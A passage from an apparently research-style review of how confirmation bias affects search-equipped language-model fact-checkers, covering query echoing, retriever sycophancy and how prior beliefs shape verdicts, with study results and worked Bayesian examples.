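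Positive testing fails when every case that fits the guess also fits the true rule. In Wason's task, any sequence that fits "even numbers going up by two" also fits "increasing numbers", so the answer to a positive test is always "yes". The lecture query has a similar flaw, because it would return the same result whether or not the claim were true. A better positive test is to search for something that should exist only if the claim is true, such as an official prize citation that names relativity.

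Wason's experimenter always answered participants, but a web search may return nothing relevant to the claim. The verifier's default rule then determines the verdict. So as long as a positive query looks for something that would be good evidence if found, it is more dangerous under the lenient rule, which accepts the claim by default.

### How language models test their own guesses

Jhaveri and colleagues had models alternate between guessing a hidden rule and testing a set of three numbers against it, for 45 rounds. The researchers chose starting numbers that fitted several possible rules. For example, the rule behind −9, 55, −71 could be that all the numbers are odd, that their signs are mixed, that at least one is a multiple of 3, or that the largest is in the middle. Each model played 80 games under each set of instructions. Another model turned every guess into a short program, which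 checked whether the next three numbers tested fitted that guess.

The paper's eleven models include three Qwen3 models counted twice, with and without a "thinking" mode in which they write out their reasoning first. Under ordinary instructions, all eleven ran more confirming tests than disconfirming ones. The reported ratios imply that 58% to 88% of tests were confirming. The models found the rule in 6% to 73% of games.

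The researchers then tried two methods that psychologists had developed for people. In Think-in-Opposites, the model picks a feature of an example and tests numbers that have the opposite feature. In Dual-Goal, it looks for two rules, one for the sets that fit and one for those that don't, so a "no" becomes evidence for the other rule. These are the averages for the six models in thinking mode, calculated from the reported results:

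| Instructions | Tests that were confirming | Games in which the model found the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 78% | 42% |
| Think-in-Opposites | 69% | 55% |
| Dual-Goal | 61% | 57% |

The paper's headline improvement, from 42% to 56%, matches the results for only these six models. For the five models without thinking mode, neither method significantly changed the balance of tests. Think-in-Opposites raised their success rate by about 6 percentage points, and Dual-Goal lowered it by about the same amount.

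Jhaveri and colleagues also found that, within both the thinking and non-thinking groups, models that ran more disconfirming tests tended to find more rules. But turning on thinking mode made all three Qwen3 models succeed more often and run a larger share of confirming tests. Qwen3-32B's success rate rose from 33% to 41%, and its share of confirming tests from about 67% to 88%. The proportion of disconfirming tests is therefore a poor measure of how well a model investigates. A model can run many of them and learn little if it chooses them badly or misinterprets the answers.

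The results also suggest that disconfirming tests are more useful for some types of rule than others. With Dual-Goal, all six thinking models did better on rules about signs, such as "mixed signs". Four of the six did worse on rules about properties of numbers, such as "all prime". One would expect roughly this pattern from Klayman and Ha's argument that positive tests are more useful when the true rule is narrow. However, each group had only 15 or 25 games per model, and Think-in-Opposites did not produce the same pattern.

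Models can also learn the habit through training. Jhaveri and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B on tests it had produced under Think-in-Opposites. Afterward, it found 64% of rules when given ordinary instructions, up from 41%. It also improved from 57% to 77% on a different game, which involved working out which objects switch on a machine. The smaller Qwen3-8B showed no significant improvement on that game.

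These experiments show that models tend to favour confirming tests when they investigate their own guesses. The models weren't given a claim to check, and every test in the game had a clear and truthful answer. They also didn't have to write search queries or decide whether a vague page counted as a "yes".

### Where search agents get their queries

*LiveBrowseComp* (2026) tests whether AI search agents discover answers or merely look up what they already suspect. It mainly uses BrowseComp, a set of difficult questions that give several clues to an obscure answer. It measures success with pass@4, the percentage of questions that a model gets right at least once in four attempts.

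Models could answer many of the questions without tools, and MiniMax M2.5 scored 44.5 on BrowseComp this way. For every model examined, more than half of the search queries contained key information that first appeared in the model's own reasoning rather than in retrieved text, and the share passed 60% in later rounds.

When a search retrieved evidence for the right answer, the models often did not use it. Evidence counted as used if it appeared in the model's reasoning or final answer within the next three rounds. The rate of use ranged from 24.7% for GLM-5.1 to 32.2% for DeepSeek v3.2. This measure would miss evidence that a model returned to later.

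In one test, the researchers removed every document that supported the right answer from a fixed library, leaving irrelevant and misleading ones. Average pass@4 across six models fell from 26.1 without search to 6.2 when they searched this library. MiniMax M2.5's score fell from 44.5 to 8.0.

The researchers also wrote 335 new questions that depend on obscure facts from the previous 90 days. Without search, all the models scored below 2% on these. With search, the 11 models scored between 14 and 36 points lower than on BrowseComp, while people solved about the same share of both sets (31% and 30%). Memory evidently contributes a good deal to the models' BrowseComp scores.

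The researchers conclude that search works largely as a "confirmation channel" for the models' own guesses. The blocked-search result fits this poorly if confirmation means keeping a belief regardless of the evidence. MiniMax M2.5 answered at least 36.5% of the questions correctly from memory but failed on them when its searches found no support. In a verifier, the same behaviour would lead to rejecting true claims rather than accepting false ones.

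The instructions may explain part of the drop. The closed-book prompt told models to make their "best educated guess" when uncertain, while the default search prompt told them to avoid "unsupported speculation". A model that followed each prompt would answer more questions without search than with it, even if the misleading documents had no effect. Using the same instruction about guessing in both prompts would show whether the difference in wording contributed to the drop.

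When a puzzle is built from scattered clues, the quickest approach can be to propose a candidate answer and search to check it. Starting from a guess doesn't by itself make the query biased, and what the model does with the result matters more.

*SearchAtlas* (Sang, Li and colleagues, 2026) offers some support for this. The study traced how information moved through 1,350 searches by five agents, and scored each search partly on its use of unsupported prior knowledge. The score separated right answers from wrong ones better when it counted prior knowledge only where it fed into the final answer. On one benchmark, the chance that a correct search outscored an incorrect one was 0.840 with that restriction and 0.777 when prior knowledge counted anywhere in the search.

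In one of their cases, an agent linked a question's clues to the singer Bruno Mars without evidence. The guess was reasonable to test, but the agent kept gathering material about him even after retrieving facts that contradicted the question's requirements.

These agents were all answering questions, whereas a verifier is given a candidate answer in the claim itself. The share of queries that came from the agents' own reasoning therefore can't show how often a verifier would repeat the claim in its queries.

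### What verifiers search for

No published study appears to have sorted the queries of working fact-checking verifiers into these four habits. The closest measurement is in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (Xiao and Yu, 2026). When a user suggested a wrong answer and asked the model to check it, the share of queries naming that answer rose from 14% to 79% for GPT-5.6 Luna, but only from 0% to 2% for Claude Haiku 4.5. Echoing therefore seems to vary greatly between models.

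Developers sometimes design verifiers to reuse the claim's wording in their queries. *Towards Robust Fact-Checking* (2025) describes an agent that writes several queries per claim from different angles, using the claim's keywords and entities along with synonyms and alternative phrasings. *Standing on the Shoulders of Giants* (2026) gives fact-checking agents written guidance that lists query mistakes to avoid and requires a search for counter-evidence. Such instructions show what developers intend, but a verifier's actual searches may differ.

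Writing more queries helps only if they differ. *Agentic Search in the Wild* (2026), a study of more than 14 million search requests, found that in the type of session most prone to repetition, about a third of the steps from one query to the next were repeats. If a verifier behaves the same way, its five queries about Einstein's prize could all echo the claim with small changes in wording.

In *(Fact) Check Your Bias*, Bakke and Heggelund (2025) deliberately slanted a fact-checking system's search by having Llama 3.1 write supporting, refuting or neutral text about each claim, which influenced the evidence retrieved. About half of the evidence was unique to each perspective, but the final verdicts remained fairly stable. The model sometimes refused to write supporting text for claims it judged false. Such refusals might protect a verifier from falsehoods it already judges doubtful, but not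 from shared errors, which it judges true.

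## How search engines return evidence that agrees with the query

A query that repeats a false claim does harm only if the repetition affects which pages the search engine returns. Retrievers are programs that score pages by how similar they are to the query. When the query repeats a false claim, a page can score highly because it makes the same claim.

### How a page gets its score

The standard keyword method, BM25, adds up a score for each query word that appears on the page:

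$$\text{score} = \sum_{t} w_t \, \frac{f_t\,(k+1)}{f_t + k\,(1 - b + b\,\ell)}$$

Here *w*ₜ is the weight of word *t* (higher for rarer words), *f*ₜ is the number of times the word appears on the page, *ℓ* is the page's length relative to the average, and *k* and *b* are constants. Each repetition of a word adds less than the one before, and a match counts for less on a long page.

If a page of average length uses a word once, the fraction equals 1 and the word adds its full weight. In the echoing query "Einstein 1921 Nobel Prize in Physics theory of relativity", "relativity" might have a weight of 7, "theory" 2, and the other main words 20 in total. A page stating that Einstein won the prize for the theory of relativity would then score 29, while a page with the official citation, which names the photoelectric effect, would score 20. These weights are invented, but any positive weights would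 give the same order.

A page that debunks the claim would also score 29, because BM25 matches words without regard to whether the page asserts or denies the claim. A query that echoes the claim therefore favours both kinds of page over pages that state the truth in other words.

Embedding retrieval can match different words with similar meanings. A language model called an encoder turns the query and each passage into vectors, which are long lists of numbers, and the score is usually their dot product:

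$$\text{score} = \sum_{i} q_i\, d_i$$

Developers train encoders to give a high score to passages that answer the query, so a search for a town's "sister city" can return a page saying that the town "is twinned with" another. But the encoder represents a whole passage as one vector, and a single decisive word, such as "not", may hardly change that vector.

Embedding retrievers also favour exact wording. Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues (2025), in *Collapse of Dense Retrievers*, compared scores for pages that contained the answer but used different forms of a name. Two widely used retrievers, Contriever and Dragon+, consistently scored a page higher if it used the same form as the query. When a query asked about "Seyhun", a page that called him "Seyhun" scored higher than one that called him "Houshang Seyhoun". Retrievers also favoured short pages and pages with the answer near the beginning.

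Fayyaz and colleagues then tested these weaknesses together. They paired a document that repeated the subject's name but did not answer the question with one that had the answer in the middle of eight unrelated sentences. Eight retrievers preferred the document with the answer in only 0.4% to 8% of 250 cases. These figures represent a worst case, because real pages rarely surround a fact with unrelated text as the test documents did. One placed the publisher of a video game in a passage about a Nigerian town. A milder version would be a short page claiming that Einstein won the Nobel Prize for relativity, competing with a long biography that gives the real reason halfway through.

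Commercial search engines also rank pages by signals such as links and a site's reputation, which could lift the Nobel Foundation's page above a page that matches the query more closely. Most of the experiments below test retrievers that don't use those signals, so the effect may be smaller for a verifier that uses a commercial engine.

### Opinions

Chen and Choi (2024), in *Open-World Evaluation for Retrieving Diverse Perspectives*, tested what they call retriever sycophancy, by analogy with chatbots that tell users what they want to hear. They took contentious questions, such as whether ChatGPT will do more harm than good, and used either the supporting or the opposing view as the query. They measured the lean of the top five results as

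$$\Delta = \frac{p-n}{p}$$

where *p* is the percentage of documents containing the supporting view and *n* the percentage containing the opposing view. If 30% support and 20% oppose, the lean is 0.33. The measure isn't symmetrical, since swapping those percentages gives −0.5.

On Wikipedia, the results from every retriever, including BM25 and the embedding retrievers, leaned further towards whichever view the query stated, supporting or opposing. The pattern also held on two collections of web pages for every retriever except DPR, an embedding retriever trained on Wikipedia that found few relevant web pages. People who share a view tend to express it in similar words, which is enough to explain the pattern.

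Even when a question took no side, if the top five results contained only one of the two views, it was significantly more often the supporting one, for all the retrievers. *Beyond Relevance* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2024) found a similar pattern in a collection with equal numbers of supporting and opposing documents. When a search found a relevant document, it supported the argument 55.5% to 66.1% of the time, depending on the retriever. The researchers call these queries neutral because they did not ask for either side, but the queries still contained the argument as a statement, such as "It should be allowed to have military recruitment in schools". They were therefore close to what a verifier would write if it repeated the claim in its query.

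The lean is much smaller when both queries discuss the same story from the same angle. In *Retrieval Sensitivity to Identity Signals in Queries* (Tang, Deas and colleagues, 2026), a model wrote 3,723 pairs of left- and right-leaning questions about news stories. One pair was about whether raising the minimum wage would fairly reduce inequality or unfairly eliminate jobs. Five embedding retrievers and BM25 all returned articles that leaned slightly towards the questioner's side. The average gap between the results for the two questions was 0.023 to 0.045 on a scale from −2 to 2. Replacing one left-leaning article in a list of ten with a right-leaning one moves the list by 0.2, so the gap equals one such replacement for every four to nine pairs of questions.

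Tang and colleagues then adjusted for how partisan each question's vocabulary was. The gap remained for every retriever, including BM25, which responds only to words. Tang and colleagues take this as evidence that the retrievers respond to more than surface wording. But the BM25 result means the adjustment must have missed some of the effect of wording, and it may have done so for the embedding retrievers too.

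### From opinions to facts

These results may not carry over to factual claims. Each side of a political argument has many pages written in its own vocabulary, so rewording the query can replace one side's pages with the other's. A factual error may have few pages that assert it. If it is a famous misconception, many pages may debunk it, and they usually repeat its wording. A query that echoes the error could then return pages that debunk it as easily as pages that assert it. Echoing should do the most harm when many pages repeat a falsehood, few debunk it, and the pages that state the truth don't mention the falsehood.

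If repeating a claim in the query favours pages that agree with it, a verifier could ask for evidence against the claim. The factual part of *Beyond Relevance* suggests that retrievers often fail to follow such an instruction. Each query gave a sentence of evidence and asked for a claim that it supported or one that it refuted. BM25 did best, with the right claim in its top five results 53.7% of the time, while Contriever managed only 1.9%. The two versions of each long query differed only in the word "supports" or "refutes".

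A neutral query can also return slanted results if the retriever favors answers that match what it learned in training. Its encoder is built from a language model, which has already learned many facts and misconceptions. Avigad, Ravfogel and Goldberg (2026), in *Search-by-Answer Bias in Retrieval Models*, tested whether this knowledge affects the scores. One query was about the citizenship of a man named Mukul Roy, and two passages were identical except that one gave his citizenship as Indian and the other as Bulgarian. Both addressed the question, so a retriever unaffected by prior knowledge would not consistently score the familiar answer above or below the alternative across such pairs.

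Avigad and colleagues tested eight retrievers on 1,000 examples each, using only cases where the retriever's underlying model assigned a higher probability to the familiar answer than to the alternative. DPR ranked the passage with the familiar answer higher in 62.5% of cases, and Qwen3-Embedding-8B, the largest model tested, did so in 94.6%. This preference tended to be stronger when the difference in probability was larger.

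In a harder test, the familiar answer appeared in a passage about something else. The retrievers ranked passages such as "Mukul Roy died in India" against passages such as "Mukul Roy has citizenship in Bulgaria", where only the second addressed the question about citizenship. They ranked the first kind higher in 36.6% to 65% of cases. The remark about Einstein's Nobel lecture is also of the first kind, so a retriever that strongly associates Einstein with relativity might rank it highly even for the neutral query "Nobel Prize in Physics 1921 prize motivation".

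In many of these examples the familiar answer was true and the alternative false, so the bias would have helped a verifier. It would do harm if the retriever's model had learned a falsehood, but the experiment did not test this directly. Avigad and colleagues did, however, find that on real questions with several correct answers, every retriever ranked evidence for the familiar answer above evidence for the others. An embedding retriever is in effect a third model, and it may not be independent of the policy and the verifier because it may have learned some of the same falsehoods. For example, a verifier built on Qwen3 that searches with a Qwen3 retriever could get results that favor its own misconceptions.

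### Searching with a made-up document

Some systems deliberately base the search on a model's own guess at the answer. In hypothetical-document search, a model first writes a passage that might answer the question, and the retriever looks for real documents that resemble it. The passage can help even if it is false, because an answer usually resembles other answers more closely than it resembles a question. But its details come from the model's memory, so errors there can misdirect the search. If the question is why Einstein won the Nobel Prize, a passage about the photoelectric effect would steer the search towards the right citation, while one that wrongly credits relativity might steer it towards documents about eclipses and curved space.

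Bakke and Heggelund used this technique to slant the evidence in their experiment. They ran HerO, a fact-checking system built from open models, on 500 claims with the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1. The model wrote passages about each claim, which were used as BM25 queries to search a fixed collection, and an embedding model reordered the results. The system then turned the evidence into questions and answers and gave one of four verdicts. They compared HerO's normal instructions with three variants that asked for supporting, refuting or balanced passages.

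Supporting passages raised the share of "supported" verdicts by 4 percentage points, or 20 claims, and lowered the share of "refuted" verdicts by the same amount. With refuting or balanced passages, the share of verdicts in each category changed by at most 0.8 points. These small changes are the main evidence against the idea that slanted searches produce slanted verdicts.

The searches differed less than the headline figure suggests, however. Bakke and Heggelund measured overlap by dividing the number of documents on both lists by the number on either. The overlap was 0.42 for supporting and refuting passages and 0.56 for refuting and balanced ones, so about half of the combined documents appeared on only one list. But if the two lists are the same length, they share 59% of their documents in the first case and 72% in the second. The documents at the top may overlap even more. In one example,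 the four versions of the search had two of their top three pieces of evidence in common.

More verdicts may also have changed than the totals show, because the totals stay the same if ten claims move from "supported" to "refuted" and ten others move the opposite way. The four versions gave three different verdicts on the claim in that same example, that the politician Matt Gaetz was part of a company that paid 75 million over hospice fraud. HerO's overall score also fell from 0.518 to 0.49 with refuting passages, although the verdict totals barely moved. Offsetting changes in verdicts could explain this, but the score also depends on the quality of the evidence. Counting how many individual claims changed verdict would show whether the totals hide such changes.

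To the extent that the verdicts were stable, there are at least three possible reasons. The evidence may have been redundant, with different documents conveying the same facts. The model's prior belief may have determined the verdict regardless of what the search returned. Or the model may have been good at finding decisive evidence among slanted material. Bakke and Heggelund suggest the first and third.

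Redundancy seems likely because the collection drew on fact-checking sites. Supporting and refuting passages also share many keywords. For the claim that Sean Connery wrote to Steve Jobs refusing to appear in an Apple advertisement, the refuting passage denied that Connery ever declined such an offer. BM25 would find many of the same documents with either passage as the query. The same slant might be more harmful on the open web, where fact-checks are a small share of the possible results.

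Prior belief can't easily explain all of the verdicts. When Llama judged the 500 claims closed-book, it answered "not enough evidence" for 235, but the full system gave a different verdict on 227 of these. The full system also supported only 38 of the 99 claims that Llama supported closed-book, a number inferred from the reported figures. Evidence therefore seems to have changed many verdicts, although the two set-ups also used different instructions. A model can also answer "not enough evidence" when it has a belief about the claim. In one case, Llama gave this verdict after an explanation that suggested the claim was false.

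Refusals probably had a small effect on the slant. Llama refused to write 214 of the 4,000 supporting passages, which would have weakened the slant for the 94 claims affected, including the claim that 5G causes COVID-19.

Two further tests could distinguish between the three explanations. In the first, researchers would replace all the evidence with documents that clearly favour the opposite verdict. In the second, they would keep one decisive document and change the slant of the others.

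| Explanation for stable verdicts | All evidence reversed | Decisive document kept, others slanted |
|---|---|---|
| Redundant evidence | Verdict changes | Verdict changes |
| Prior belief settles the verdict | Verdict stays | Verdict stays |
| Reader is robust to slant | Verdict changes | Verdict stays |

A model that tends to answer "refuted" would produce the same results as one with a strong prior belief that the claims are false. HerO refuted two-thirds of the claims under its normal instructions, so the tests should include claims about invented people, since the model can't have specific beliefs about them.

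### When people search to check false news

People can also end up more misinformed after searching. Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues (2023), in *Online Searches to Evaluate Misinformation Can Increase its Perceived Veracity*, asked people to judge recent news stories and encouraged some of them to search online first. According to Scimex's *Fact checking fake news may make you believe it*, the study included 3,006 people, and those encouraged to search were 19% more likely to rate false stories as true. This increase is relative, so if 30 in 100 people would otherwise have believed a false story, about 36 would believe it after searching. Four repetitions gave consistent results.

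The effect was concentrated among people whose searches returned lower-quality information. Aslett and colleagues also found that searching increased belief in true stories from low-quality sources, but their evidence that it did so for true stories from mainstream sources was inconsistent. Searching therefore seems to have made stories from unreliable outlets more believable whether or not they were true, as we would expect if the search results mostly repeated the stories.

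Query wording could contribute to this harm. Someone who pastes a false headline into a search engine is searching for pages that share its words, which may be copies of the story or articles from sites that repeated it. A query about the underlying event could find reliable reports that describe it differently. The overall effect of searching doesn't show how much of the harm comes from wording. Researchers could measure that by assigning people to search with either the headline or a neutral query for the same story.

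The experiment also can't show how often an AI verifier would make the same mistake, because models may be better or worse than people at recognising unreliable sites. But a verifier that copies the claim into its query could receive the same poor results. The stories in this study were recent, so reliable outlets may not yet have published corrections.

### Claims with no reliable page

Sometimes no query or ranking method will help because no reliable page addresses the claim. Researchers call such a gap a data void. Data voids often affect claims about breaking news and obscure people, but usually not contentious questions. Chen and Choi pooled the top 100 results from several retrievers. The pool from their largest web collection covered every listed viewpoint for 89% of questions, while the top five results from their best retriever did so for only 40%. The relevant documents mostly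 existed, so better ranking could have found them.

In a data void, a search may find nothing or only unreliable pages. If a policy invents a school prize for a little-known lawyer, the search will probably find nothing, and the verdict then depends on the verifier's default rule for claims without evidence. If a few unreliable sites repeat the invention, even a verifier that rejects unsupported claims may pass it, because the only evidence appears to support it.

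Some voids exist only for a particular wording. Promoters of a false theory may coin a phrase that nobody else uses, so searching for the phrase returns only their pages, even though reliable sources cover the subject in ordinary language. A verifier can find those sources by describing the subject in its own words.

When a search finds nothing, the verifier can still ask whether a true claim would have left a trace. By Bayes' rule, silence multiplies the odds that the claim is true by

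$$\frac{P(\text{nothing found} \mid \text{true})}{P(\text{nothing found} \mid \text{false})}$$

If someone had won a Nobel Prize, a competent search would almost certainly find a page about it. The probability of finding nothing might be 0.01, so finding nothing would be strong evidence against the claim. If a lawyer had won a school prize, that probability might be 0.9, so finding nothing would be very weak evidence against it. Both estimates assume that the search would have found a page if one existed, which a verifier can't take for granted when its only queries restated the claim.

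## How prior belief shapes the reading of evidence

A verifier can open the right page and still give the wrong verdict, because its prior belief can influence how it interprets the page's bearing on the claim. Such errors also occur after live searches, but most of the experiments below give the model its evidence directly, which rules out a poor search as the cause.

### Charitable reading

Charitable reading means treating a passage as support for a claim when the passage doesn't address the claim, supports only part of it, or contradicts it. The table shows the main forms of charitable reading, using the false claim that Einstein won the 1921 Nobel Prize in Physics for the theory of relativity.

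| Form | What the verifier reads | How the verifier turns it into support |
|---|---|---|
| Counting partial support as full | The citation honours "services to Theoretical Physics" | Relativity is theoretical physics, so the citation must cover it |
| Accepting a related entity or date | Einstein's Nobel lecture was about relativity | The topic of the lecture must be the reason for the prize |
| Taking silence as agreement | A biography mentions the prize and relativity but gives no reason for the prize | Nothing in the biography contradicts the claim |
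| Discounting a contrary passage | The citation singles out the photoelectric effect | The committee must have had relativity in mind as well |

The Nobel citation mentions Einstein's services in general before naming one discovery, which suggests that his other work counted too. Relativity was a large part of that work, so a verifier that already believes the claim can make a reasonable-looking case that the citation covers relativity. But the general phrase would fit a claim about Brownian motion just as well, so it gives no reason to prefer one claim over the other.

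A charitable reader who takes a source's silence on a claim as agreement reports support that isn't there, so the claim can pass even under the strict rule. This error is therefore different from applying the lenient default rule.

A verifier that believes a claim is false can make the opposite mistake, for example by rejecting a true claim because a page words it differently. Careless readers also make these mistakes without any belief about the claim. To show that prior belief is responsible, researchers need to know what the verifier believed before it read anything.

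### When a prior belief should count

Having a prior belief isn't a bias in itself. Web pages contain errors, and a verifier that ignored everything it knew would believe whatever it read last. Bayes' rule gives the right balance:

$$\frac{P(\text{true} \mid \text{passage})}{P(\text{false} \mid \text{passage})} = \frac{P(\text{true})}{P(\text{false})} \times \frac{P(\text{passage} \mid \text{true})}{P(\text{passage} \mid \text{false})}$$

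The first fraction on the right is the prior odds, and the second measures the strength of the evidence. Suppose an anonymous forum post contradicts the claim about Einstein, and such a post is twice as likely to exist if the claim is false as if it is true. Suppose an official citation that names other work is 100 times as likely if the claim is false. These invented figures give the following probabilities that the claim is true:

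| Before reading | After the forum post alone | After the citation alone |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 82% | 8% |
| 50% | 33% | 1% |
| 10% | 5% | 0.1% |

A verifier that starts out 90% confident in the claim should still lean towards it after reading the forum post but reject it after reading the citation. If it stayed at 82% after the citation, it would have given an official record no more weight than an anonymous post.

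The test for bias is how much a passage changes a verifier's odds, rather than the verifier's final belief. The same passage should multiply the odds by the same factor whatever the verifier believed beforehand. A verifier may reasonably trust a source less after the source contradicts a well-founded belief, but Bayes' rule already includes that belief in the prior odds. A verifier that also treats the passage as weaker evidence because the passage contradicts its belief counts that belief twice.

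The prior odds also have to match the verifier's actual record. Zheng and colleagues' verifier was right on 85.1% of its high-confidence claims, or odds of about 6 to 1. If a passage is more than about six times as likely when a high-confidence verdict is wrong as when it is right, the verifier should change the verdict, however certain it was.

A verifier can pass this test and still not be independent of the policy. After reading the forum post, a verifier that started out 90% confident in the claim because it shares the policy's false belief still accepts the claim, while one that started at 50% rejects it, though both read the post correctly. Unbiased reading corrects a shared error only if the counter-evidence is strong enough to outweigh the belief.

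### Evidence against a confident belief

In *Diagnosing LLM Arbitration Behavior over Pre-evidence Epistemic States in RAG-based Fact-Checking*, Sun, Shang and colleagues (2026) used a test called PAVE (Prior-Aware Verifier Evaluation) to measure how often models change their verdicts when evidence contradicts them. RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, means giving a model retrieved documents to work from.

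Seven models first gave repeated closed-book verdicts on claims from fact-checking datasets. A model counted as confident about a claim if it gave the same verdict every time, and as uncertain if it didn't. Its verdict could also be right or wrong, which gives four possible states. When the verdict was wrong, the model then saw genuine evidence, and the correction rate is the share of wrong verdicts it corrected. When the verdict was right, the model saw false evidence produced with GPT-4o, and the persistence rate is the share of correct verdicts it kept.

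| Model | Confident errors corrected | Uncertain errors corrected | Confident correct verdicts kept | Uncertain correct verdicts kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v3 | 40.75% | 66.99% | 71.70% | 44.05% |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | 43.65% | 60.02% | 56.33% | 48.50% |
| Phi-4 | 42.76% | 58.57% | 49.43% | 48.84% |
| Qwen3-32B | 29.75% | 47.37% | 50.59% | 60.82% |
| Mistral-7B | 26.36% | 27.26% | 71.59% | 55.76% |
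| GPT-4o-mini | 24.73% | 57.59% | 40.23% | 25.33% |
| Llama3-8B | 30.80% | 40.16% | 29.95% | 33.00% |

All seven models corrected uncertain errors more often than confident ones, although the difference for Mistral-7B was under one percentage point. The models corrected an unweighted average of 51% of uncertain errors and 34% of confident ones. Four of the models made more confident errors than uncertain ones, and about nine in ten of DeepSeek-v3's errors were confident.

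If DeepSeek-v3's rate held for shared errors, a verifier built on it would still accept 59% of the shared errors it was confident about, even if it always found and opened the counter-evidence. This estimate is rough because the errors in PAVE include true claims that the models rejected as well as false claims that they accepted.

The gap between confident and uncertain errors doesn't prove bias, because under Bayes' rule a firmer belief also takes stronger evidence to overturn. The low correction rates would be more worrying if all the evidence were strong enough to convince a careful reader, but some of it was weak. One false claim was that Mitt Romney gave Massachusetts a government health care system that was bankrupting the state. The genuine evidence shown for it describes when he signed the law and how it influenced federal legislation but doesn't mention the state's finances, so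 a model that kept its belief after reading it was not necessarily biased.

The prompt also told the models to use "the provided information and your internal knowledge", so those that relied on a prior belief were following instructions. The models might have made more corrections if the prompt had restricted them to the evidence.

Most of the models are small, and all are older than the current leaders, which may do better. Within the Llama 3 family, the 70-billion-parameter version was much better than the smaller ones at accepting genuine evidence while resisting false evidence. The effect of confidence also reversed in a further test on 3,000 health claims, where Llama3-8B corrected 73.59% of its confident errors and 55.39% of its uncertain ones, and Phi-4 corrected 60.53% of its confident errors and 55.29% of its uncertain ones.

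Five of the seven models changed confident verdicts more often in response to false evidence than to genuine evidence. GPT-4o-mini abandoned about 60% of its confident correct verdicts but only 25% of its confident errors. Gemini-2.5-flash changed equally often for both, and only DeepSeek-v3 responded more to genuine evidence. One likely reason is that GPT-4o wrote some of the false passages to contradict the correct verdict, while genuine web text often addresses a claim only indirectly. False evidence also swayed most models more when GPT-4o had written a new passage than when it had only swapped names and dates in a real one. The comparison therefore doesn't separate the effect of a passage's truth from the effect of how directly it addresses the claim.

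Models responded differently to recent events. Sun and colleagues collected 3,995 true claims about events in 2024 and 2025 that the models had judged wrongly without evidence. Shown a relevant Wikipedia passage, Llama3-8B corrected 94.81% of its confident errors, three times its rate on the older claims, while Gemini-2.5-flash corrected only 28.65%. Sun and colleagues conclude that models generally accept new information more readily than they revise a mistaken belief. But because every claim in this set was true, a model that answered "support" whenever a passage mentioned the right event would also have scored highly. Some of Llama3-8B's apparent openness could therefore be a tendency to read passages as supporting the claim.

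Sun and colleagues also propose a method for deciding when to ignore the evidence. It samples several verdicts with the evidence and several without it (closed-book), and keeps the closed-book verdict if the evidence makes the answers much less consistent. This gave the best overall accuracy for four of six models in a test where half the evidence was false. However, the method could preserve shared errors. If a verifier confidently believes a falsehood, its closed-book verdicts are consistent, so the method discards good counter-evidence that makes the verdicts much less consistent.

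### Evidence that points both ways

Each passage in PAVE's main test was meant to support one side, but real searches often return evidence both for and against a claim. In *Cherry-pick Override*, Xu (2026) gave four models 150 claims from the AVeriTeC dataset that annotators had labelled as having conflicting evidence. The models received the annotators' evidence and could answer "supports", "refutes", "conflicting" or "not enough information". Mistral Small 4 still gave a one-sided verdict on 21.3% of the claims, GPT-5.6 Terra on 29.3%, Claude Sonnet 5 on 30.0% and gpt-oss-120b on 48.0%.

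These rates come from a prompt that strongly encouraged the "conflicting" verdict. It described four situations that call for the verdict, gave three examples, and included an instruction not to reduce a conflict to "refutes". The rates rose to between 59.3% and 64.4% with a prompt that only named and briefly defined the four options.

The judges could often detect the conflict. Xu showed each model the same evidence in a fresh conversation and asked whether it contained both support and refutation, with a quotation for each. GPT-5.6 Terra found both in 29 of the 44 cases where it had given a one-sided verdict, and Claude Sonnet 5 in 28 of 45. On claims where a one-sided verdict was correct, Terra reported a conflict only 7.5% of the time and Sonnet only 11.6%. The other two models failed a validity check that Xu had set in advance, so their results don't show whether they could detect the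 conflict.

The judges seem to have discounted contrary passages, since they could quote the evidence that their verdicts set aside. However, a judge that recognises a conflict when asked may not have noticed it while reaching its verdict. Another of Xu's tests partly addresses this objection by having the judges list the evidence for and against each claim before giving a verdict. GPT-5.6 Terra still gave 27 one-sided verdicts, and in 18 of them its own list included evidence for the other side. Making the list reduced its one-sided verdicts from 29.3% to 18.0%. But where all the evidence was on one side, it reported a conflict in 20% of cases, up from 9%.

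The judges also returned "supports" or "refutes" for 8.6% to 28.6% of the 35 claims labelled as lacking enough evidence, depending on the model. This resembles treating a lack of evidence as support, but the rates include "refutes" verdicts. Only a wrong "supports" verdict would give a policy undeserved reward, and Xu's main rates combine both types of verdict.

Adding judges doesn't reliably solve the problem. A panel of three older models gave one-sided verdicts on 18.7% of the conflicting claims. In 13 of the 27 cases with complete votes, one judge had declined to take a side and the other two outvoted it.

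The labels are open to dispute. One claim was that face masks cause hypoxia, a shortage of oxygen. The evidence contradicted it for healthy people but raised a concern about lung patients who wear N95 masks for long periods. The panel answered "refutes" with an average confidence of 0.96, and many readers would agree. When two people reviewed 20 claims from the dataset, one found conflicting evidence for three claims and the other for two different ones.

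Xu's experiment also doesn't show why a judge favours one side. If prior belief is the cause, a judge's one-sided verdicts should match its closed-book answers more often than the balance of the evidence would explain.

### Reading a claim beside the policy's answer

A verifier with no prior belief about a claim can pick one up from the policy. Some verifiers are given the question and the full answer along with the claim, to clarify what the claim refers to. *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (Niwa, Yamada and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of including this text. The claims came from models' answers to 85 questions about misleading information on Japanese social media. Professional annotators checked each claim against web pages from approved sources and recorded the passage that settled it.

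Six models then judged 1,738 of the claims as supported, refuted or lacking enough information. In the easiest condition, they received the claim, a reference date and the annotators' passage. Performance was measured by macro-F1, which gives the three verdicts equal weight and has a maximum of 1. Adding the question and full answer had these effects:

| Model | Claim, date and passage | Question and full answer added |
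|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-Swallow | 0.684 | 0.350 |
| Qwen3-Swallow | 0.666 | 0.352 |
| LLM-jp-4 | 0.741 | 0.370 |
| Mistral-Nemo-Ja | 0.745 | 0.334 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.776 | 0.714 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.761 | 0.750 |

The first four are small open models, and their scores roughly halved. Without the surrounding answer, LLM-jp-4 labelled 54% of claims "supported", close to the true share of 53%. When it could see the answer, it labelled 93% that way, even though it was instructed to judge only the claim and use the other text only to resolve references. Niwa and colleagues suggest that these models treated the surrounding answer as evidence for the claim.

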